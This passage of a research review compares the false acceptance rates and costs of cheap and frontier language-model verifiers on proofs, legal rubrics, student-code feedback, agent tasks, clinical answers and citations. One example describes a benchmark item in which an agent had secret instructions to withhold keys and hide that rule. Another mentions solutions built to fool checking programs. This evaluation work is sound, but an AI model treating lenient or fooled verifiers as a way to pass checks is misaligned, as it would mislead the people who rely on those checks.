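Three verifiers cost between $27 and $30, and their accuracy ranged from 71% to 84%. Qwen3-235B cost about a seventh as much and was more accurate than two of them. Since 64% of the proofs were wrong, rejecting every proof would have been 64% accurate. GPT-4.1 was less accurate than that, and Claude Sonnet 4 was only 7 points more accurate. However, the three most accurate models in the table were also the three most expensive.

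Accuracy does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about 86 of the 292 proofs, so its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were false rejections, to 46%, if all were false acceptances. The table is therefore evidence that reliability varies at a given price, but it does not show how false acceptance rates vary.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model verifiers with experts on university-level proofs and found that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama accepted every proof the experts passed, it must also have accepted some they failed, equal to at least 22.5% of all proofs. The experts failed 32.3%, so Llama's false acceptance rate was at least about 70%. Frontier models were also lenient, but less so. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated mean scores by up to 0.18 in the more abstract subjects.

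### A benchmark team that turned cheap verifiers down

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that compares the style of correct proofs, so the researchers first needed a verifier to filter out incorrect ones. Two of them had led the work on the Open Proof Corpus, which had concluded that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do. But frontier models were too expensive to run at the scale they needed, so they tried three cheaper ones: OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained on the Open Proof Corpus to judge proofs; xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast; and GPT-OSS-120B.

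They rejected all three for open-ended proofs, reporting that the models were either not accurate enough or significantly biased in favour of certain generators. They don't say which problem applied to which model, and they give no error rates for this trial, so the finding is more an experienced team's judgement than a measurement. The reported bias still matters, because a verifier that accepts flawed proofs from one generator more readily than from another will rank the generators wrongly, even when its average error rate is low. Grayzel's ProofBench data may show such a bias, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 2.8 percentage points fewer proofs than the experts when the proofs came from an older DeepSeek model, but 6.9 points fewer when they came from OpenAI's o3.

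Petrov and colleagues solved their problem by switching to questions with a known final answer. GPT-OSS-120B filtered the solutions by first comparing the answer with the known one and then checking that the solution justified each step. On 200 random solutions this filter was 93.5% accurate, and 10 of its 13 errors were false acceptances, mostly of solutions that skipped an important step. The accuracy may be slightly overestimated because people inspected only the 17 solutions on which GPT-5.4 disagreed with the filter, so a wrong solution that both accepted would have gone unnoticed. The team kept the cheaper filter because running GPT-5.4 on the whole benchmark would have cost about $4,800.

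The same paper shows that a grader's accuracy on one test can overstate its accuracy on another. OPC-R1-8B judged 83.8% of proofs correctly in the Open Proof Corpus test, which came from the same source as its training data, but only 71.5% of the 200 new solutions. Petrov and colleagues attribute the drop to harder problems and to stronger generators, whose wrong solutions are more convincing.

### How much the correct proof explains

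GPT-OSS-120B matched frontier models in one study and belonged to a group that trailed them in another, and a team that tried it on open-ended proofs found it unsatisfactory. Grayzel's explanation, that having a correct proof leaves the verifier less work to do, fits the failure patterns that Naik and colleagues found. A verifier that can compare a proof with a complete argument may more easily notice a missing case or an invalid step.

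Tests that only add a reference solution suggest a smaller effect. Dekoninck and colleagues did this on their 292 proofs and found gains that they describe as small and not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points for Qwen3-235B and 2.8 for o3, hardly changed for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fell by 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-235B's gap to GPT-5 shrank from 7.5 points to 4.1, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 8.

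A reference solution can even make grading worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that giving models both a correct solution and a marking scheme improved most models' agreement with the experts. But some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them, because they often failed to follow the solution and made things up instead. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that adding a reference solution to a marking scheme made grading slightly worse.

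Reference solutions may matter more for partial credit than for deciding whether to accept a proof. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading without a reference, gave weak and incomplete proofs too many marks but still separated good proofs from the rest fairly well. Its partial marks improved when it worked from reference solutions in several steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) also concludes that a verifier with neither a reference nor a marking scheme has trouble judging how much progress an incomplete proof makes. These errors don't affect the decision to accept or reject a proof as long as the inflated marks stay below the pass mark.

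The two main studies also differed in ways unrelated to the reference solution, of which reasoning effort is probably the most important. Grayzel ran every model at the highest effort available. In the exploratory sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest, a larger change than any effect of a reference solution that Dekoninck and colleagues measured. Naik and colleagues did not use high effort for the small models in their main comparison, but when they did so for a subset of 400 proofs, both accuracy and consistency improved.

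The pass mark may also have mattered. Grayzel's verifiers could pass a proof as almost correct, while those of Naik and colleagues had to call it correct or incorrect. Being able to spot small flaws matters less when a proof can pass with them. On IMO-GradingBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 18% to 20% of the wrong proofs in Grayzel's sample when given a correct proof, but only 14% in the other study without one. This comparison is rough because the prompts, samples and labels differ, but it suggests that the gap between the cheap models and the frontier model closed partly because the frontier model was more lenient in Grayzel's set-up, and not only because the cheap models improved.

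The reference solution therefore probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for all of it. A user who relies on Grayzel's result to justify a cheap verifier should also match the other conditions, above all the high reasoning effort.

### What the samples are too small to show

The frontier models' false acceptance rates in Grayzel's trial come from a single run on 143 wrong proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 25 of them, which is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 25%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 16, which is compatible with about 7% to 17%. These 95% intervals treat the proofs as independent, but the proofs all come from 30 problems, so the real uncertainty is greater. The sample is too small to show that DeepSeek accepts fewer wrong proofs than Opus.

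The larger set does not help with this, because Grayzel could not afford to run the frontier models on it. GPT-OSS-120B's false acceptance rate was 14% on the 200 proofs and 18% on all 1,000, and nobody knows whether Opus's rate would also have risen. The ranking of the cheap models changed too: GPT-OSS-120B led on the small sample and DeepSeek led on the full set. But the gap between DeepSeek and Gemma on this benchmark, 63 false acceptances against 183, is far too large to be due to chance, and it reappeared in the 600 held-out proofs.

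Some measures cannot detect differences in leniency, however large the sample. *QED-Nano* found minimal differences between the models it considered as graders on two benchmarks, one with 438 human-marked solutions. But it compared each solution's mark with the average mark the same grader gave to all solutions of that problem. A grader that gave every solution two points too many would look perfect by this measure, although it might pass many wrong proofs.

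Errors in the experts' labels also limit these comparisons. When two experts marked the same proof in the Open Proof Corpus, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that a single expert is wrong about 5% of the time. If the same held for IMO-GradingBench, about 17 of the proofs labelled wrong would be correct, and a perfect verifier would appear to have a false acceptance rate of nearly 3%. That matters little for a rate like Gemma's 28%, but it would be about half of the 5% measured for GPT-5.2. Differences of two or three points among the strictest verifiers may therefore reflect errors by the experts as much as differences between the models.

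## Comparisons on legal work, code feedback and agent tasks

Outside mathematics, a verifier usually checks work against a list of requirements, because there is rarely a single correct answer. Labels are also harder to get. Some researchers pay people to label every item, some treat a stronger model's verdicts as correct, and some rely on existing test programs, so an error rate means something different in each case.

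### Legal work, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the standard

Harvey, a legal AI company, publishes LAB, a benchmark for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Each task has its own rubric, often with more than 50 criteria, and the work passes only if it meets all of them. Calling a frontier model for every criterion is expensive, so Harvey worked with LangChain, which sells tools for building and evaluating agents, to look for cheaper verifiers.

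In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Kimi K2.6 complete 40 of the tasks, which covered mergers, tax, venture capital, and trusts and estates. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked the work against 2,348 criteria, one per call, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct. A false acceptance is therefore a criterion that Opus marked as failed and the cheaper verifier marked as passed.

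| Verifier | False acceptance rate, one criterion per call | False acceptance rate, whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |

DeepSeek was the cheaper of the two, and the companies estimate it costs 60 to 1,000 times less than a frontier verifier. It often made mistakes on work that related to a requirement but did not meet every part of it. A revised prompt lowered its rates slightly. Haiku's record on citations, covered in the next section, is rather different.

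Some of Haiku's false acceptances could be mistakes by Opus, but probably not most of them. With one criterion per call, DeepSeek, which comes from a different developer, agreed with Opus on 89.3% of the criteria that Opus failed. Even if Haiku passed all of the other 10.7%, it must also have passed at least 37.7% of the criteria that Opus failed despite DeepSeek failing them too.

DeepSeek's rate is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria and disagreed on about 100. If, hypothetically, Opus failed 500 criteria and GPT-5.5 passed 50 of those, GPT-5.5's measured false acceptance rate would be 10%, about the same as DeepSeek's, and nobody would know which frontier model was right. DeepSeek's true rate could also be higher than the measured one, because the study counts DeepSeek's verdict as correct when it and Opus both pass flawed work. No lawyers' verdicts were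 available to settle such cases.

LangChain also has a commercial interest in the subject. The post ends with an advertisement for its evaluation platform, and customers are more likely to run large evaluations if a cheap verifier is good enough. This interest is less likely to have biased the finding about Haiku, which counts against a cheap model.

Because work must meet every criterion to pass, Haiku would accept work that fails one criterion at most 48% of the time, and DeepSeek at most 11%. If the work fails three criteria and the verifier's errors are independent, these limits fall to 11% and 0.1%. A lenient verifier is therefore most likely to accept flawed work when it fails only a few criteria. False rejections also accumulate. Under the same assumption, a verifier that wrongly fails 2% of satisfied criteria would reject 64% of perfect work on a task with 50 criteria.

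### Rubric checks with human labels

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 verifiers on a similar task with human labels. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing one criterion with one piece of work. In about two thirds of the items the work is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, and in the rest it is a record of a coding agent at work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

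In a simplified example of a false acceptance, an agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or keys and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and explained that a rule forbade it. The verifier had to judge whether the agent had kept its instructions secret. It wrongly concluded that the agent had, because the agent had revealed the rule but no key.

The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria. The last row compares human annotators with the final labels.

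| Verifier | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

On research reports, DeepSeek was only 1.5 points behind Opus, which fits the legal results. It was slightly ahead of the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 (89.4%). The cheap models fell further behind on the coding records, where the evidence for one criterion can be scattered over dozens of steps. GPT-OSS-120B trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.5 points on reports and by 12.3 on coding. But the coding set contains only 145 unmet criteria, so small differences there may be due to chance.

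Peng and colleagues also examined the frontier models' mistakes. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more lenient and Opus was strict about details. A model's strictness can therefore depend on the kind of work it grades. If Opus is as strict about legal documents as it is about research reports, some of the verdicts counted as false acceptances in the legal study were reasonable.

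A small model can also be the best verifier. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four verifiers with expert labels on more than 3,400 criterion checks from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, and GPT-5 mini performed best. It was also highly self-consistent, at 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. The result supports using GPT-5 mini on similar work, but a comparison of only four verifiers is weak evidence about cheap models in general.

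Checking a whole rubric in one call saves money because the verifier reads the work once instead of once per criterion. Trivedy and colleagues found that this cut costs about tenfold but lowered agreement with Opus for every model. Haiku's false acceptance rate fell, so its false rejection rate must have risen enough to outweigh that improvement. Peng and colleagues found that grouping criteria made little difference on research reports. On coding records, however, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. Checking a whole rubric in one call may therefore make a verifier much less accurate on long records.

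### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues reported the highest false acceptance rates. They had models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and experts labelled the feedback from six of those models. The experts judged 453 of the 5,973 pieces of feedback invalid. About four fifths of these gave incorrect advice, and the rest referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

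Most of the 14 verifiers accepted nearly all the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any verifier.

At those rates, Gemini would catch about 242 of the 453 invalid items and reject about 894 of the 5,520 valid ones, so nearly four out of five rejections would be mistakes. With so few invalid items, even a fairly good verifier raises mostly false alarms, so this does not make Gemini a worse judge than the others. Its Youden's J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a verifier that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones.

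More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 verifiers, and only 2% was caught by every one of them. Jain and colleagues did better than majority voting by letting a few rejections override the majority, as a later section explains.

The verifiers also returned no usable label for about 9.7% of the feedback, sometimes because they garbled the text they were meant to label. A system that accepts an item whenever its label is missing would have a higher false acceptance rate than the rate calculated from usable labels alone.

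These rates may not hold for other verifiers, for two reasons. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. The prompt also presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work, which may have encouraged the verifiers to accept it, although it warned that the feedback could be invalid. The study did not test whether the teaching assistant framing had an effect. It found that models ranked highly for general chat quality did not always have low false acceptance rates.

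### Programs that reject too much

Verifiers can also err in the other direction. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 agent tasks, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a software bug. Each model saw the task and its environment but not the solutions its program would judge. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that they had already labelled valid or wrong.

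On average across tasks, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones, depending on the model. The table pools the results over all tasks for six of the models. Its wrong solutions contain ordinary errors, such as a missing step or an incorrect value.

| Model that wrote the programs | Wrong solutions accepted | Valid solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
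| GPT-5.6-sol | 1% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 34% |
| GPT-6-astra | 5% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 67% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest false acceptance rates here, but its programs accepted only a third of the valid solutions, half as many as Opus's or Kimi's did. They rejected some of the rest and gave no verdict on the others because they crashed or ran out of time.

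On the 80 tasks in which success depends on what the agent did or how it left a database or app, GPT-5.6-sol's programs accepted 0% of the solutions designed to fool a checker, but only 23% of the valid ones. Many of the programs rejected every solution to their task. In detailed records for nine of the models, such programs produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. Rejecting everything guarantees a false acceptance rate of zero, so that rate doesn't show that these programs can recognise errors.

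In one banking task, for example, GPT-6-astra wrote a program that rejected any solution using operations not on its list of permitted ones. The task allowed a harmless query that reads a customer's dispute history, but the list left it out. All nine valid solutions used this query, so the program rejected them all. The model had tested the program on its own solution, but that solution did not use the query, and the test never finished.

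The bias depended on the type of task. When the models' programs only had to check which functions an agent had called and with what arguments, they accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, and eight of the 19 models were better at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. On average, the programs accepted 40% of valid solutions on software fixes and 28% on the 80 tasks described above.

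A checking program rejects valid solutions that its rules don't cover. A model that reads the work directly can accept such solutions, but it can also accept wrong ones that sound plausible. This difference helps explain the contrast with the feedback study. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 46.5% of the invalid feedback when it judged the work itself, while the programs it wrote accepted 3% of ordinary wrong solutions. The tasks also differed, so the form of checking may not explain the whole gap.

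The agent framework also made a large difference. Yin and colleagues ran all the models in one common framework and some of them also in their developers' own. If missing verdicts count as errors, Claude Opus 4.8's J rose from 0.54 in the common framework to 0.66 in Anthropic's, while GPT-5.6-sol's fell from 0.53 to 0.26 in OpenAI's. The frameworks differ in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and the study can't show which of these caused the changes.

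### Marks instead of verdicts

Some studies compare marks on a scale. These don't give a false acceptance rate, but they can show where cheap graders have trouble. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared two full-sized OpenAI models with their "mini" versions and with Claude 3.5 Haiku on work that experts had marked. The table shows the average distance between each model's mark and the experts', as a percentage of the marking scale.

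| Grader | Student essays | Responses to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 11.4% | 15.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 13.3% | 26.3% | 6.0% |

All five models did about equally well on essays, but on specialised biology Haiku's error was more than twice that of GPT-4.1. There were only 48 biology answers, but the 95% intervals for these two models do not overlap. GPT-4.1 mini stayed close to GPT-4.1 throughout. A buyer who tested these graders only on essays would have missed Haiku's weakness in biology and seen no reason to pay for a larger model.

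Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item of the biology rubric per call. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. A weak grader may therefore need many more calls to reach an accuracy similar to a stronger grader's, which offsets part of its price advantage.

These models are now old, and the measure treats a mark that is too high the same as one that is too low.

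*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rwanda, shows the direction of the errors more clearly. Five language models and local clinicians answered questions from community health workers, who provide basic care in their own neighbourhoods. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five verifiers then rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions. A verifier counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

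The best verifier, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, matched them on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini and GPT-5 were both leading models at the time, but Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. With the same pass mark, Gemini would accept many answers the clinicians considered inadequate, and GPT-5 would reject many they considered good enough. Gemini also favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

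The choice of verifier made almost no difference on one criterion, demographic bias (for example, by sex or ethnicity). The clinicians found some bias in the answers, but the verifiers gave nearly every answer a perfect score, so anyone using them to screen for bias would accept almost everything. The verifiers did not fail in this way on the related question of whether an answer suited local conditions.

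Claude cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so it could still be worth using on the criteria where it matched clinicians. The prompts were simple, and Williams and colleagues suggest that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might narrow the gap.

The type of criterion probably matters as well. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria examined. HealthBench uses yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, while the Rwandan study used general ratings. Even with specific questions, some verifiers are unreliable. On 50 HealthBench items that at least three physicians had judged, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the model Luna scored 62.7% when it checked the whole rubric at once, compared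 with about 87% for the physicians. DeepSeek scored 81.7% and Gemini 86.5%, and neither was clearly worse than the physicians in so small a sample.

### When the standard may be wrong

As with the graded proofs, the reference labels are sometimes wrong. In RuVerBench, two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers then settled the disagreements by checking the evidence again. Measured against the final labels, one group had a balanced accuracy of 86.2% on coding records, lower than GPT-5.4's 89.4%. If that group's labels had been used as the reference, some of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts would have counted as errors.

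Test programs can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because of faults in the original materials, mostly in the programs that checked solutions. In 35 of those tasks, the program counted skipped tests as passed, so it could accept work that had not been fully tested. Using these programs to label solutions would have made some of a verifier's correct rejections look like errors.

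It is unclear whether the Rwandan study has a correct standard. The clinicians discussed their scores until they were within one point of each other, and the study dropped the few cases they could not resolve. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other clinicians, more strongly than any verifier favoured answers from its own model family, so a verifier without that preference would seem too lenient towards the models' answers or too harsh towards the clinicians'. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. The verifiers agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, but that does not settle the question, because they may share blind spots, as they did on demographic bias.

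Uncertain labels could explain the small gap between DeepSeek and Opus on research reports, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek on legal work. Labels are more certain when the errors are planted. Yin and colleagues created many of their wrong solutions by planting errors, for example by removing a required step, so they knew what was wrong with each of these before any verifier checked it.

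## Tests with planted false claims and fabricated citations

Planting errors, for example by changing a date, reversing a conclusion or swapping an author's name, lets researchers count false acceptances for each type of error. Citations suit this method because it is usually a matter of fact whether a source supports a claim or whether a cited paper exists.

### Claims checked against web pages

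Leung and colleagues produced a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, in which each claim linked to a source. They altered about 60% of the claims using 19 kinds of edit. These included changing a number, place or name, reversing cause and effect, exaggerating an impact, and mixing true and false statements. One altered claim was the description of a Taylor series as a finite sum, mentioned earlier. The report yielded 624 claim-source pairs. Eight verifiers judged whether each source was relevant and, separately, whether it supported the claim.

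Only 115 of the pairs (18.4%) should have passed on factual support. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, so many of those must have lacked support too. The test therefore mixes planted errors with ordinary ones.

The paper reports F1 and kappa for each verifier. These scores and the number of supported claims determine how many claims each verifier wrongly accepted and how many it wrongly rejected, to within one or two claims.

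| Verifier | Relative cost | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | Supported claims rejected (of 115) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 12 (2%) | 54 (47%) | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 49 (10%) | 22 (19%) | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 25 (5%) | 38 (33%) | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 71 (14%) | 21 (18%) | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 53 (10%) | 23 (20%) | 0.85 |
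| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 10 (2%) | 52 (45%) | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 13 (3%) | 42 (37%) | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 15 (3%) | 37 (32%) | 0.82 |

Price did not predict accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost the same numbers of errors, although Gemini cost 14 times as much. Opus had the highest F1, but the confidence intervals for all eight verifiers overlapped. Flash Lite had higher balanced accuracy than Opus at about a 27th of the cost. The verifiers differed much more in strictness. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about seven times as many unsupported claims as Gemini 3.1 Pro and rejected fewer than half as many supported ones.

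The eight verifiers together caught nearly all the negations and about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as crediting the wrong person, understating a number or mixing in some truth. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main fault was rejecting supported claims. Every verifier rejected at least 18% of them. The high catch rates come partly from this strictness, since a verifier that rejects almost half of the supported claims will also reject many altered ones without having found the alteration.

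Haiku's 10% is far below the 48% of unmet criteria it accepted in the legal study. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The verifier had to fail any claim that the page contradicted, omitted or gave no way to verify, whereas a legal criterion often requires judging whether a long document has done enough.

The wording of the relevance criterion clearly affected the results. Verifiers had to judge relevance partly by whether the source provided "supporting information", so they could fail a relevant page because the claim about it was false. Sonnet rejected about 46% of the relevant sources and accepted almost none of the irrelevant ones, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted nearly a quarter of the irrelevant ones.

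The study can show only a limited amount about individual models because all the claims it tested come from a single document, and two of the verifiers, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, helped make the labels. They were among six models that proposed labels. A person then reviewed all the labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Overall, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on relevance and Opus had the highest on factual support. On the disputed cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus's F1 on factual support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Opus may have benefited from labels it had helped set, although only 115 of the disputed cases concerned factual support.

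### Claims that a source contradicts and claims it never mentions

A claim can lack support because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't mention it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests these two problems separately. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, written like the summaries lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and don't mention the remaining quarter.

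A language model created contradicted claims by reversing the outcome, swapping one named party for another, dropping a condition or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. It created absent claims by adding a plausible detail, a precedent the court never cited or an argument the court never discussed. The verifiers received the full text of the decision.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate, all false claims | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
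|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 11% |

On average, the verifiers accepted 15.4% of claims that were absent from the decision and 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted. GLM-4.7 accepted 9.55% and 1.18%, an eightfold difference. Llama accounts for much of the gap between the averages, but the other six verifiers still accepted 9.9% of absent claims and 4.3% of contradicted ones. A verifier can reject a contradicted claim by finding the sentence that conflicts with it, but to reject an absent claim it has to conclude that nothing in the whole decision supports it.

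Invented precedents were the hardest type, and Llama classified only 24% of them correctly. Among the contradicted claims, those that confused the majority with a dissent were the hardest. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each classified 77% of these correctly, compared with 95% and 91%, respectively, of the claims with a reversed outcome.

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that models often relied on their own legal knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section of the traffic law that defines this offence, so the benchmark labels the claim as absent, but models accepted it. Accepting it is an error if the verifier must use only the supplied text. But a lawyer might reasonably call the claim supported, so some of the measured false acceptances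 depend on how strictly one defines support.

All seven verifiers are either open-weight models or Google's cheaper Flash models. Their false acceptance rates in the table vary more than fivefold, though all are priced well below the top tier. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because it also extracted the real examples on which the synthetic claims were modelled. The models mostly made different mistakes, and only eight claims were misjudged by all seven.

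GPT-OSS-120B rejected 2% of supported claims in this study, compared with 47% in the study on web pages, and accepted 9% of unsupported claims, compared with 2%. PARCEL's supported claims may have been easier to recognise because a model wrote them directly from the decision.

Researchers have also used planted errors to train cheap verifiers. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a family of small models trained to check claims against documents, partly on realistic false claims that GPT-4 helped to create. The best, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a 400th of the cost. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo and colleagues re-tested verifiers of this kind and judged about 16% of the benchmark items to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the rankings substantially. Frontier models given a few worked examples were among the best verifiers,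 while small trained verifiers had the most room to improve on claims requiring complex reasoning.

### Fabricated references checked from memory

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that an audit found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its benchmark contains 2,526 references, some genuine and the rest invented or altered in 14 ways. Twelve models received only the reference itself, with its title, authors, venue and year. They could not search, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

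The main test set has 513 genuine references and 606 false ones. Kim and colleagues report the share of false references each model detected. The false acceptance rate is one minus that share. The table omits Qwen3-VL-235B, whose results were almost the same as Qwen3-235B's. Costs are estimates, and those marked "at least" exclude hidden reasoning.

| Verifier | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | False references accepted | Genuine references rejected | Youden's J |
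|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 9% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at least $3.30 | 52% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 8% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Mistral Large | $1.68 | 28% | 25% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 16% | 41% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | at least $0.51 | 10% | 62% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | at least $0.38 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
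| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.25 | 9% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.17 | 39% | 15% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.17 | 14% | 53% | 0.33 |

False acceptance rates varied widely at similar prices. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B cost the same, but Llama accepted nearly three times as many false references. In the top price tier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more than half of the false references, while the two Claude models accepted fewer than a tenth.

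Some of the low false acceptance rates are misleading. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted about as few false references as Opus, but only because it rejected most references of any kind. Four smaller Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) rejected even more, including 94% to 98% of the genuine references. Haiku accepted 13% of the false references and rejected 44% of the genuine ones.

Here the best expensive models were clearly better than the cheap ones. Sonnet and Opus had a J of about 0.75, while no model costing less than a dollar exceeded 0.47. Leung and colleagues found no such advantage when the verifier could read the source. This may be because larger models have memorized more papers, which helps only when the evidence isn't supplied. In real submissions, where perhaps 2% of references are fabricated, most of the references that even the best models flagged would be genuine.

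Stated confidence did not help identify which verdicts from Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 a person should check. Both models typically stated a confidence of 0.95, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Qwen's average confidence was only 0.008 higher when it was right, and DeepSeek's only 0.001 higher, so no cut-off could separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The Claude models' confidence was more useful. Setting aside the least confident tenth of Opus's verdicts lowered its false rejection rate from 15% to 10%.

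Detection rates varied widely with the type of error. Most models caught nearly every reference with placeholder authors such as "John Doe", but the median model missed 48% of references with another paper's authors and 33% of those with a slightly altered title. Catching these last two types requires exact recall of a real paper. An altered title might be "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need", but some alterations only removed a hyphen or changed American spelling to British, which many readers would not call errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conferences have not agreed on what counts as a fabricated reference, and found that the definition can change which verifier ranks first.

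Models that rely on memory also make more mistakes on recent papers. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, a period mostly after its training data ended.

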